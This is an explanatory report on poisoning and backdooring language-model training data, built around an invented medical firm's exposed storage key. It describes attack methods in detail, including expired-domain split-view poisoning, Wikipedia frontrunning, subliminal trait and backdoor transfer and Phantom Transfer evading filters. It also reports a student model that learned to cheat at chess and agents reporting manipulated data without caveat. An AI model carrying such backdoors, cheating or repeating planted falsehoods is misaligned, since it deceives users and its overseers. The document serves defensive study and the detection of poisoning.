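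The organisers of Poison Fountain were encouraged by Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can create a backdoor. That finding may not help them much, because it concerns a behaviour tied to a made-up trigger. They aim to cause general damage, which depends mainly on the poisoned share of the corpus, and a small campaign would have difficulty raising that share noticeably in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

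### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of more than 100 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, suggested that the sites might be meant for the crawlers that collect text for large language models (LLMs). It called this practice "LLM grooming".

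In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers, and 56 of the answers linked to Pravda pages.

A chatbot that cites a specific article has usually just retrieved it through a web search, so those links are good evidence that chatbots look the pages up but weak evidence that any model trained on them. An answer that repeats a claim without a link is ambiguous too, because the chatbot may have searched without displaying its sources, or the model may have learned the claim from Russian state media, where many of the same stories appear.

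Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the grooming account. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. They attribute the references to data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search returns whatever exists. Part of the gap between their figures and NewsGuard's probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard tested chatbots on claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it.

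The data-void explanation fits the links better than grooming does. It doesn't rule out an effect through training, which is plausible given the experiments by Graf and colleagues, in which planted text shifted the preferences of small models. To show that Pravda had affected a model through training, researchers would need a model that repeats claims found only on Pravda sites while its web search is off. A comparison with a model trained on the same corpus without those pages would be stronger evidence.

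The remedy depends on this distinction, because blocking the Pravda sites is enough only if chatbots retrieve the pages and no model has been trained on them.

### Does integrity get too little attention?

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that governments and companies neglect integrity compared with availability and confidentiality. Companies already protect availability because an outage immediately costs them revenue. Confidentiality has growing support, including a report by the research organisation RAND that sets out the threats of model weight theft and a framework of defences. Banerjee and Aarne say integrity has no equivalent that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance.

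The last part of that claim is too strong, because the NSA's 2025 guidance already contains concrete advice on protecting training data. It is easier to defend the narrower complaint that integrity lacks graded security levels like those for weight theft.

Defences against theft and tampering also overlap. Access controls, secure logs and checks on insiders make both harder, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend these measures. A company that protects its weights well therefore already has some protection against tampering. But some defences help with only one. The weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, so an alarm for large outgoing transfers might catch a thief. It would not catch an attacker sending in the 250 documents from the backdoor experiments, which came to roughly 2 megabytes of text.

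Banerjee and Aarne consider deliberate attempts by states to degrade models unlikely at present, but expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons. They worry more about what they call subversion, in which a model works for the attacker. They cite the case of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. The model DeepSeek R1 reportedly learned from that text to drop its safety rules when prompted.

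That case needs more support than they give it. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and, as with the Pravda links, a chatbot with web search can find such text without having trained on it. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so researchers could test the claim by running the model offline.

Integrity would deserve more attention even without this example. Customers notice an outage within minutes, and a company may learn of stolen weights when someone offers them for sale. But a backdoor can remain in a product for years without a complaint, so customers put little pressure on companies to deal with it. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose systems, but a small medical firm has the same problem and fewer staff to deal with it.

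### The exposed key on the first day

In the invented case, the medical-software firm keeps its 2,000,000 documents in cloud storage, where its cleaning scripts and training program read them. An employee accidentally published a script containing the storage key in a public code repository. An engineer noticed the exposed key nine days later. The firm has locked some files against changes, but nobody has yet checked which ones or opened the storage logs.

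Dubach labels each claim about an incident as confirmed, assessed (a named source's interpretation, with its evidence), unknown or corrected. On the first day the firm can confirm that an outsider could have reached the data and that anyone holding the key could have written to the files that had no locks. It does not know whether anyone read the data or wrote to it, whether a training run used altered documents, or whether any model changed as a result.

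The firm should open a case and classify the event as an exposed credential with write access to training data, with unauthorised access suspected and the integrity of the corpus unknown. It has no evidence of the alteration or motive that "data poisoning" implies, and closing the case as a routine key replacement would assume that nobody used the key.

The firm should also avoid announcing on the first day that it has found no evidence of tampering, since this would be true only because nobody had looked.

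The nine days are provisional because they are counted from the script's publication, and the key may have appeared somewhere else earlier. The engineer should find out when the firm created the key, search for other copies, and list every training run that has read the storage since the earliest possible exposure. If one of those runs produced a model, the firm needs to know before it decides what to do about the release.

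New evidence could change the classification. A successful download from an address nobody at the firm recognises would point to unauthorised access. An unexplained difference between a document and its trusted copy would establish an integrity compromise, even if the logs showed no intruder. To call the difference tampering or data poisoning, the firm would also need evidence of intent.

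## Checking the data against trusted records

The medical-software firm can find altered files among its 2,000,000 documents without reading them, by comparing each file's current hash with one it recorded earlier. This works even if the storage logs are missing, but it cannot show whether a file was sound when the firm recorded its hash.

### Hashes, manifests, signatures and logs

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length, in this case 256 bits. If someone changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" in one document, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. Nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an intruder cannot craft a poisoned document whose hash matches the original's. NSA also recommends checksums, but simple checksums guard only against accidental damage, because an attacker can adjust a file until its checksum matches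 the original's.

The manifest records each file's hash, source and date. To check the corpus, a program recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the recorded one. The program also has to look for files the manifest does not list. Otherwise it would miss 250 documents that an intruder had added without changing the old ones.

The hashes need to cover labels as well as files. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small model to recognise vehicles from street recordings, with 48 truck recordings relabelled as cars. The model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme lists hashes of the spectrograms (the images of sound used as the model's input) among the controls that catch relabelling, but the attack left those files unchanged, so only a hash that included the label would have caught it. The 48 recordings were about a quarter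 of the truck examples used in training, so an attacker might need to relabel many more in a larger dataset.

A digital signature protects the manifest itself. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. A program hashes the manifest and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest. If an intruder changes an entry, the check fails, and the intruder cannot make a valid new signature without the private key.

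An intruder could still replace the current manifest with an older one whose signature is valid. An append-only log helps expose this. Each time the firm issues a manifest, it adds a log entry containing the manifest's hash and the hash of the previous entry. Changing or removing an old entry then alters every hash after it.

Someone who controls the whole log could rebuild it from the beginning with consistent hashes. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar log for systems that connect language models to outside tools, and for this reason detection depends on preserving summary hashes of the log and exporting them elsewhere. The firm could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day.

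### Checking a large corpus in parts

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines the hashes of many documents into one. With eight documents, a program hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four values. It does the same again to get two values, and once more to get a single value called the root. Each step uses the same rule, where H is the hash function:

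parent = H(left hash followed by right hash)

Changing any document changes the root. To check document 3 alone, a program needs the document, the trusted root and three other hashes: the hash of document 4, the combined hash of documents 1 and 2, and the combined hash of documents 5 to 8. It hashes document 3, combines the result with these three in order, and compares the outcome with the trusted root.

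The number of extra hashes is about log₂ n for n documents, according to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a way to keep trustworthy records of what training data is worth. That is 21 hashes for the firm's 2,000,000 documents and only 33 for a corpus of five billion.

The tree also helps locate changes. If two roots differ, a program compares the two hashes below each root and follows only the branches that differ. It would find a single altered document among 2,000,000 in about 40 comparisons, and 1,900 altered documents in at most about 42,000. The firm would still have to read every file once to compute its current hash. With 2,000,000 documents, the firm could do without a tree, because the SHA-256 hashes take only 64 megabytes and a computer can compare them directly. A tree is more valuable for a corpus of billions of documents, or for checking one batch just before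 training on it.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that checks data and models as they load into the memory of the graphics processors used for training. The paper reports that ordinary hashing can take up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, and that the system checked datasets up to 180 times faster than the conventional method it was compared with. Part of the gain comes from using a tree, which allows many pieces to be hashed at once. The firm's corpus would not need such an elaborate system. If its documents average 10 kilobytes, they total 20 gigabytes, which an ordinary processor could hash in minutes.

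Gan and Ghodsi also used a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the pieces. If the firm adds 500 documents, it can update the total by adding their hashes, without rehashing the rest. But unlike a tree, a lattice hash does not show which document made the total wrong.

None of this proves which data a model learned from. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* limits its claim to the integrity of records, and does not claim to prove that the training was done correctly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) says researchers still need to explore methods for proving that every training step used only the recorded data. For now, the firm has to rely on its training program's own log of the files it read.

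### Official guidance

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partner agencies recommends using these tools throughout a dataset's life. Before taking in a dataset, an organisation should check it for malicious or inaccurate material and sign the version it accepts. It should then keep the data in a signed, append-only database where feasible. Anyone who makes a permanent change, such as cropping an image, should store the result as a new entry, document the change and sign it. The earlier version remains available for comparison.

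The agencies want these signatures to resist quantum computers, which could one day break common signature methods. Dahme explains that someone could save signed manifests today and use a quantum computer years later to forge records of where a model's data came from. This matters for records that people will rely on for a decade or more, but it is a minor concern for a firm that has just publicly exposed a storage key.

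If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. The guidance does not specify what the certificate must cover. A certificate that only identified the database would remain valid after a stranger with a working key had changed the contents, so the organisation should also check a signed manifest or root. In Dahme's design, the training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if the root has changed.

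NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this assurance, because a supplier that never looked for poisoning could honestly give it. The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but the 250-document experiments, published later in 2025, suggest that this does little against a backdoor.

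Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that the most advanced developers use storage that allows each file to be written only once, require more than one person to approve changes to a dataset, re-hash files regularly, and keep copies in separate locations. They acknowledge that many such measures slow developers down. Even a small firm could afford to re-hash its files and keep a separate copy.

A firm with a suspect corpus will find more practical help in the 2025 guidance than in later official guidance, which is either broader or about a different problem. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes an information sheet that treats training data as one part of a supply chain, alongside models, software, hardware and outside services. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* covers ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and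 CISA published on 16 October 2026. These deal with AI agents that take significant actions without instruction. The agencies treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so such a model falls outside their main definition.

### When the hashes match but the data is bad

Matching hashes don't rule out tampering if the firm made the manifest after the change. Suppose an intruder alters 200 documents on the second day of the exposure, and the firm creates its first manifest on the fifth. The manifest will contain the hashes of the altered documents, so those documents will pass later checks. Investigators should compare the manifest's date with the earliest time at which the key could have leaked. If the manifest was made after that time, they need an older backup or a fresh copy from the original source.

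The intruder may also have been able to edit the manifest. If it is stored with the documents, the exposed key gives access to both, and the intruder can alter a document and replace its hash. Signing the manifest protects against this only if the intruder could not reach the signing key. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that hashes the dataset and the model during training and signs the record, so that anyone can later check the stored files against it. Its prototype signs every record with a single key that the platform manages, so someone who stole that key could forge any record.

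An authorised job can damage the data and then update the manifest correctly. A faulty script that converts grams to milligrams might multiply a dose by 100 instead of 1,000, save the file, and record the new hash. The file would match the manifest even though the dose was wrong. An attacker could do the same by altering the script, since the job would still run under an approved account. Banerjee and Aarne describe a related attack in which someone swaps the algorithm that filters out bad data for a less accurate one. They recommend logging every transformation of the data, which would at least let the firm find everything a bad script had processed. The firm should also keep hashes of its scripts.

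Finally, an attacker may have poisoned the material before the firm collected it, in which case the stored copy still matches its hash. Hashes can help here only if someone trustworthy recorded them before the attacker changed the material.

### The two web attacks of 2023

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get poisoned material into well-known datasets. The official warnings about expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots draw on this work.

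The first attack, split-view poisoning, targets datasets that are distributed as lists of links. The attacker buys expired domains that appear in the list and replaces the content there. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images with their captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The researchers found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. With $1,000, an attacker could control between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset.

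The attacker cannot change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the images was enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images from domains that together cost no more than $1,000. The attack made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and, without serving any poisoned images, counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. The one domain in an older dataset that looked suspicious belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

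The other attack, frontrunning, places a false passage on a site just before a scheduled snapshot. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when it would copy a given article. Editors often reverse vandalism within minutes, but about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. The researchers used these timings to calculate the 6.5% figure for English Wikipedia that NSA later cited. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they noted that limits on editing and bans on abusive users would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

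Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the publisher computes them before the attack and the user's program rejects any image that does not match its hash. They do not stop frontrunning, because the false passage is already in the snapshot when Wikipedia publishes it. Defenses against frontrunning instead give editors time to remove the passage. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. A developer can get some of the same benefit by comparing a snapshot with the next one and setting aside passages that editors removed in between.

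### What dataset publishers changed

Before Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, only two of the ten datasets in the original study came with cryptographic hashes of the images, and most of the popular download programs for those two ignored the hashes. A later version of the paper reports that six more datasets, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B, had added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they saw. But three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the researchers published the attack, had no such hashes.

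A hash can be used to detect a replaced image only if it was computed before the replacement. The publisher of COYO-700M, a list of links to images, took nearly a year to collect the links, and by the day of release an attacker could have bought domains holding 0.1% of the images for less than $1,000. Hashes computed from a fresh download that day could have recorded an attacker's images as the originals.

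Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to its snapshots. In May 2025 the NSA still described the snapshots as taken at known times, though it may have been repeating the 2023 findings. A developer should check the current procedure before relying on either account.

Strict hash checks also discard a lot of good data. In one 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, about 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize or re-encode images for ordinary reasons, which changes the hash. COYO-700M uses perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

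*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that slightly rewording a text also produces a very different hash, even when the meaning stays the same. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look at a file, but not evidence that the change was harmful.

### The 1,900 files that differ

In the invented case, the medical-software firm made and signed its manifest three weeks before the employee published the script containing the storage key. The firm keeps the manifest and the signing key in a separate account that the exposed storage key could not open. An engineer recomputes the hash of every document and finds that 1,998,100 match the manifest and 1,900 differ. No documents are missing and none have been added.

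For each of the 1,900 files, the engineer then looks for a logged job that was supposed to change it. Such jobs account for 1,640 of the differences. They include a script that converted laboratory units and another that removed patients' names. The other 260 differences have no recorded explanation.

These 260 files establish an integrity compromise but don't prove that it was tampering. An employee may have corrected some documents by hand, or a job may have crashed before writing its log. The hashes also don't show when the files changed, only that it was after the firm made the manifest. The storage service's modification times may narrow this down. If all 260 files last changed before the key became public, the key is an unlikely cause, unless it had leaked elsewhere earlier.

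The firm should compare each of the 260 files with a backup copy to see what changed. These files make up only 0.013% of the corpus, but several experiments created backdoors with fewer documents. The firm also has to screen the files further to decide whether the changes are harmful, and trace which models trained on them.

The 1,640 explained differences need a check too. A log entry shows that a job wrote to a file, but an intruder might have altered the file before the job ran. The job would then have carried the alteration into its output, and the log would seem to account for the whole difference. The engineer can test this by running the same version of the script on the backup copy. If the output's hash matches the current file's hash, the job explains the whole difference, provided the script is sound and always gives the same output for the same input. Any file that fails this test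 belongs with the 260.

The 1,998,100 matching documents are the same as they were when the firm made the manifest. Any that were poisoned at their source are still poisoned. Someone could also have altered a document before a training run and restored the original afterward. Its hash would match today even though a model had been trained on the altered version. The storage service's version history could reveal this, as could a record of hashes made when the training program read the files.

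## Screening the data for planted examples

Hashes cannot reveal documents that were already bad when the medical-software firm hashed them. To find those, or to screen data that never had a manifest, the firm has to examine the text itself. Each screening method detects a particular difference between planted and ordinary examples, and misses planted examples that lack it. The methods also flag some clean documents, which can number in the thousands in a corpus of 2,000,000.

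### Duplicates and odd text

Searching for duplicates needs the fewest resources of any method. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near-copies, a program splits each document into short overlapping runs of words and counts how many runs two documents share. A duplicate search would quickly find the 20,000 documents that the firm's faulty script wrote ten times each. It would find an attacker's documents only if the attacker reused text, and would also flag the consent forms and standard discharge advice that recur in medical records.

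A program can also list rare strings that appear in many otherwise different documents. In the 250-document experiments, every poisoned document contained the same made-up trigger followed by random tokens. The trigger would stand out in such a list. The random tokens would also raise each document's perplexity, so a filter that flags hard-to-predict text would probably catch the documents.

An attacker can avoid both checks by writing fluent text and using a topic as the trigger instead of a strange word. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in data that also raised a model's score on a well-known test, which gives developers a reason to use the data. In one dataset, they labelled posts about AI as negative when they were not. They did not need to alter the posts, so a filter for odd text would find nothing unusual.

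Wu and colleagues had a language model write new training examples from poisoned test questions, then discarded any that closely resembled the originals. Even so, the backdoor worked on at least 90.33% of triggered inputs. But the researchers poisoned 2% to 10% of the original data, and the attacks relied on wrong labels or answers, so checking the answers might have exposed many of these examples.

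### Outliers in a model's internal representations

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Texts that the model treats alike tend to have similar activations. Two methods from 2018 use this to look for poisoned examples in the training data of classifiers, models that sort inputs into labelled classes.

Activation clustering starts by training a classifier on the suspect data. It then divides the activations of all the examples with one label into two groups. Suppose a classifier sorts patients' letters into urgent and routine, and an attacker adds an odd abbreviation to some urgent letters and labels them routine. The "routine" class now contains ordinary routine letters and urgent letters that the model calls routine only because of the abbreviation. If the activations of the altered letters form a small, separate group, an investigator can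 read those letters. The method fails if there are too few altered letters to form a group, and it raises false alarms if a class naturally contains two kinds of letter.

The other method, spectral signatures, gives each example a score:

score = ((h − μ) · v)²

Here h is the example's list of activations, μ is the average list for its label, and v is the direction in which the examples with that label vary most. The method removes the examples with the highest scores. It works when the poisoned examples are numerous and distinctive enough to affect v. With 250 planted documents among 2,000,000, v would more likely reflect an ordinary difference, such as the one between prescriptions and letters. A corpus for a language model may have no labels, in which case investigators need another way to group the documents.

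SPECTRE, from 2021, improves on earlier methods by estimating the normal variation in a way that poisoned examples distort less. Isolation forest, a general outlier detector from 2008, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags items that are isolated after only a few splits.

Newer filters can find most poisoned examples, but they often flag many clean ones too. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as images paired with text. The filter found at least 90.0% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 poisoned corpora, but its false positive rate reached 16.2% on one corpus. The best of three older filters found 46.9% on average, with an average false positive rate of 23.0%.

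### Tracing a bad output to its sources

If a model has already given a harmful answer, investigators can estimate which training examples contributed most to it. The calculation uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would change the model's error on a particular text. One common estimate is:

support = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

The two g terms are the gradients for the harmful answer and for a training example. H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A large positive value means that counting the example more heavily in training would have made the answer more likely. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so investigators use approximations. They also need a harmful answer to trace, which they may not have if a backdoor's trigger is unknown.

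Gradients can also help screen data without a bad answer to start from. *GradSentry* (2026) presents a filter that scores each training example by the spectral entropy of its gradient, which roughly measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread over its components. In the paper's tests on datasets with no poison, the filter kept most of the examples. Two other filters, CUBE and GraCeFul, raised more false alarms on several of these datasets. Such tests are useful because a team that screens its data usually doesn't know whether it contains poison.

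### Having a language model review the documents

A language model can check what a document means, so it might detect a dose that is ten times too high in a fluent sentence. Its success depends on whether the problem is visible in a single document and on what the model is instructed to look for.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* provides a discouraging test. The paper, published in 2026, used a language model to grade question-and-answer pairs on relevance, safety, privacy and similar criteria, and also tried several anomaly detectors. Most of the filter configurations found no poisoned examples. The best result came from an anomaly detector, with an F1 score of 0.378:

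F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1 on both. Even the best filter missed most of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary material from the field.

AI agents also rarely notice poisoned data when nobody asks them to look for it. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) research questions on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. The researchers had altered real datasets to support false conclusions and placed them, with misleading descriptions, where the agents could find them. They ran the experiment 450 times.

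The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.22% of runs and reported its false findings without caveat in 49.56%. They flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6.0%), and in 23 of these they attributed it to an error in method or reporting rather than to manipulation. Even among runs in which the agents had downloaded the altered dataset, the rate was only 7.12%, so failure to find the data does not explain the low figure. In some runs, an agent questioned the genuine dataset and accepted the altered one.

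Agents given an audit written by Gyevnár and colleagues flagged the altered data in 77.33% of runs, against 8.0% for agents with the plain prompt. The audit required agents to act as rigorous, critical scientists and to check whether credible papers used a dataset, how widely people used it, whether its statistics looked odd, whether it agreed with related datasets, and whether someone might have manipulated it. No agent with the audit reported a false conclusion without a caveat. In three cases (a 2.0% false positive rate), the audit led agents to advise against using a legitimate dataset. Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating.

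These agents were analysing tables, not screening training data, so the percentages don't apply to the firm's corpus. An agent can compare accident counts with published statistics, but there is no published source to check a patient's letter against. The firm could still ask a language model to compare the doses and test recommendations in its documents with a trusted drug reference, which is a better instruction than asking whether a document looks suspicious.

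### The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook

CoSAI's 2025 framework includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data, in a format that security software can run. A program first scans the dataset for shifts in distribution (changes in how common different kinds of example are) and for label anomalies. By default, it treats any data point scoring above 0.85 as anomalous. In the playbook's last step, a person reviews the scores, compares the results with known poisoning patterns such as backdoor signatures, and judges how likely poisoning is.

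The threshold of 0.85 means little by itself, because the playbook does not define the score. One detector might score 10 of the firm's documents above 0.85, and another might score 100,000 above it. The firm should set its own threshold by running the detector on documents it has good reason to trust. If 100 of 10,000 trusted documents exceed the threshold, the false positive rate is about 1%.

The playbook also has no step for responding if the reviewer confirms poisoning. CoSAI labels it a detection playbook, which explains the omission, and covers containment and recovery elsewhere in the framework. But its sample playbooks for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input) and poisoned agent memory continue through quarantine, alerts and logging. A team that adopts the training-data playbook should at least add steps to save the flagged files, open a case and hold any training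 run that would read those files. It should also record which kinds of poisoning the scan could have found, because a low score might otherwise look like proof that the data is clean.

A scan like this would probably catch documents full of random tokens, and it might catch a large batch of wrong labels. It would probably miss 250 documents of natural medical prose, which make up 0.0125% of the firm's corpus and barely affect its distribution. If those documents have no labels, the label check wouldn't help. The scan could also miss poison already in the data it treats as normal, and it would miss planted examples whose text contains nothing visibly wrong.

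### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which researchers first reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove any output that refers to cats, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it tends to name cats more often than before.

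The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to write. Because the student starts from the same weights, learning to reproduce those changes can also move it towards the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that most of the effect comes from a few "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removes the effect, but a defender needs some idea of the hidden trait to find them.

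The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is the table of original weights, B and A are two narrow tables that the training adjusts, r is their width (the rank), and α sets the size of the addition. The transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The best rank was 8 for the cat trait and 64 for the eagle trait.

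The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. Its rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, and they consider subliminal learning a fragile way to pass on a trait.

That fragility offers only limited reassurance. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) showed that a dataset can carry a recoverable trait even when the student model does not pick it up. Small changes to the training, such as adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt, produced the trait in models that had shown no sign of it. A dataset that has no effect under the firm's current training settings might therefore have one after an engineer changes them.

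Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues transferred a backdoor in *Beyond Owls* (2026). They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then had it write 90,000 lists of numbers. The student trained on these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, although the lists contained neither names nor French. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

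Someone who only plants documents could not copy these experiments, because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position, which ordinary text files do not contain. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the French backdoor using only the written numbers, but they used 4.5 million lists, more than twice the number of documents in the firm's corpus.

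An attacker would usually also need a teacher model built from the same base model the firm uses. Such a teacher is easy to build if the firm has announced which open model it fine-tunes, and much harder if the base model is private.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* adapts subliminal learning to more ordinary training data, and its effect passes between unrelated models. The researchers used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They told a teacher model to answer concisely and used a system prompt to make it write with a positive attitude towards Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

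They then removed visible signs of the target. They used about 100 search patterns per target to discard answers that referred to it, including words such as "Parliament" and "sterling" for the UK. Next, they gave GPT-5.1-mini a description of the attack and had it rate each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment towards the target. They discarded any answer that received a rating above zero. The result looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For example, the pro-UK teacher had answered a request to explain what an API is with "A software intermediary."

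The researchers fine-tuned four models on this data and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite things. Nearly every combination of teacher, student and target worked, while models trained on clean data almost never named the target. The main exception was the pro-Stalin data generated by GPT-4.1, which was ineffective. The effect passed from Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which do not share a base model. The researchers suggest that different models learn similar associations between topics and subtle patterns of wording.

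The paper counts 11 defences applied to the data, apparently including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some defences were unrealistically strong, because the researchers told the defender about the attack and its target. This table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target after training on defended data from Gemma-3:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
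|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter, comparing with clean concise answers | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
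| Four outlier methods (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest), lowest to highest | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The word-frequency filters and the judges never flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers. On clean data, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% and the basic judge 7.8%, so their flags were little better than chance. The same two methods caught every example of a cruder backdoor that used the word "BadMagick", so they are reasonable tools against visible poison.

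The classifier had the greatest advantage because it learned from examples of the attacks it was meant to stop. It chose correctly among five classes only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It eliminated the Stalin attack but not the other three.

Rewriting helped more than the paper's description of "marginal reductions" suggests. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, and the rates for Catholicism and Stalin fell by more than half, but the rate for the UK rose. On the larger GPT-4.1, the rates after rewriting were still 60% for Reagan and 44% for the UK. Even where it works, rewriting is a poor option for medical records because it could introduce new errors.

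The tests of activation clustering and the other three outlier methods used activations from a separate model that compares sentences. Activations from the poisoned student might have given different results.

The researchers also made a backdoor version. They had Gemma-3 rewrite the instructions with a pro-Reagan attitude and, separately, write answers with a pro-Catholic attitude. They mixed 25,000 of these pairs with 25,000 clean ones. Models trained on this mix named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and the rewriting.

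Phantom Transfer is strong evidence that a filter can fail even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works. It is less relevant to the case of the exposed storage key, because the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers, which made up the whole dataset in the main experiments and half of it in the backdoor version. An intruder who altered 250 of 2,000,000 documents would probably not achieve the same effect. The risk is greater for a firm that buys an entire fine-tuning dataset from a supplier it does not know. The researchers saw nothing wrong in the samples, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a problem.

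### Testing the dataset as a whole

A trait that is invisible in any one example may still show up across thousands of them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts's SALVE method searches for a system prompt that would make the original model produce the suspect data. It first adjusts a list of numbers that stands in for the prompt until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

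SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method succeeded in 7 attempts, and seven other methods succeeded in none. When the researchers mixed the lists with unrelated data, SALVE still identified the trait whenever the mixture changed the student model's behaviour.

It also worked on Logit-Linear Selection, a poisoning attack in which the attacker writes no examples. Instead, the attacker scores genuine examples by how well they agree with a hidden instruction and keeps only the best matches. Every example kept would still match its original hash. Checking against a full manifest from the original publisher could reveal that some examples were missing, but not the purpose of the selection.

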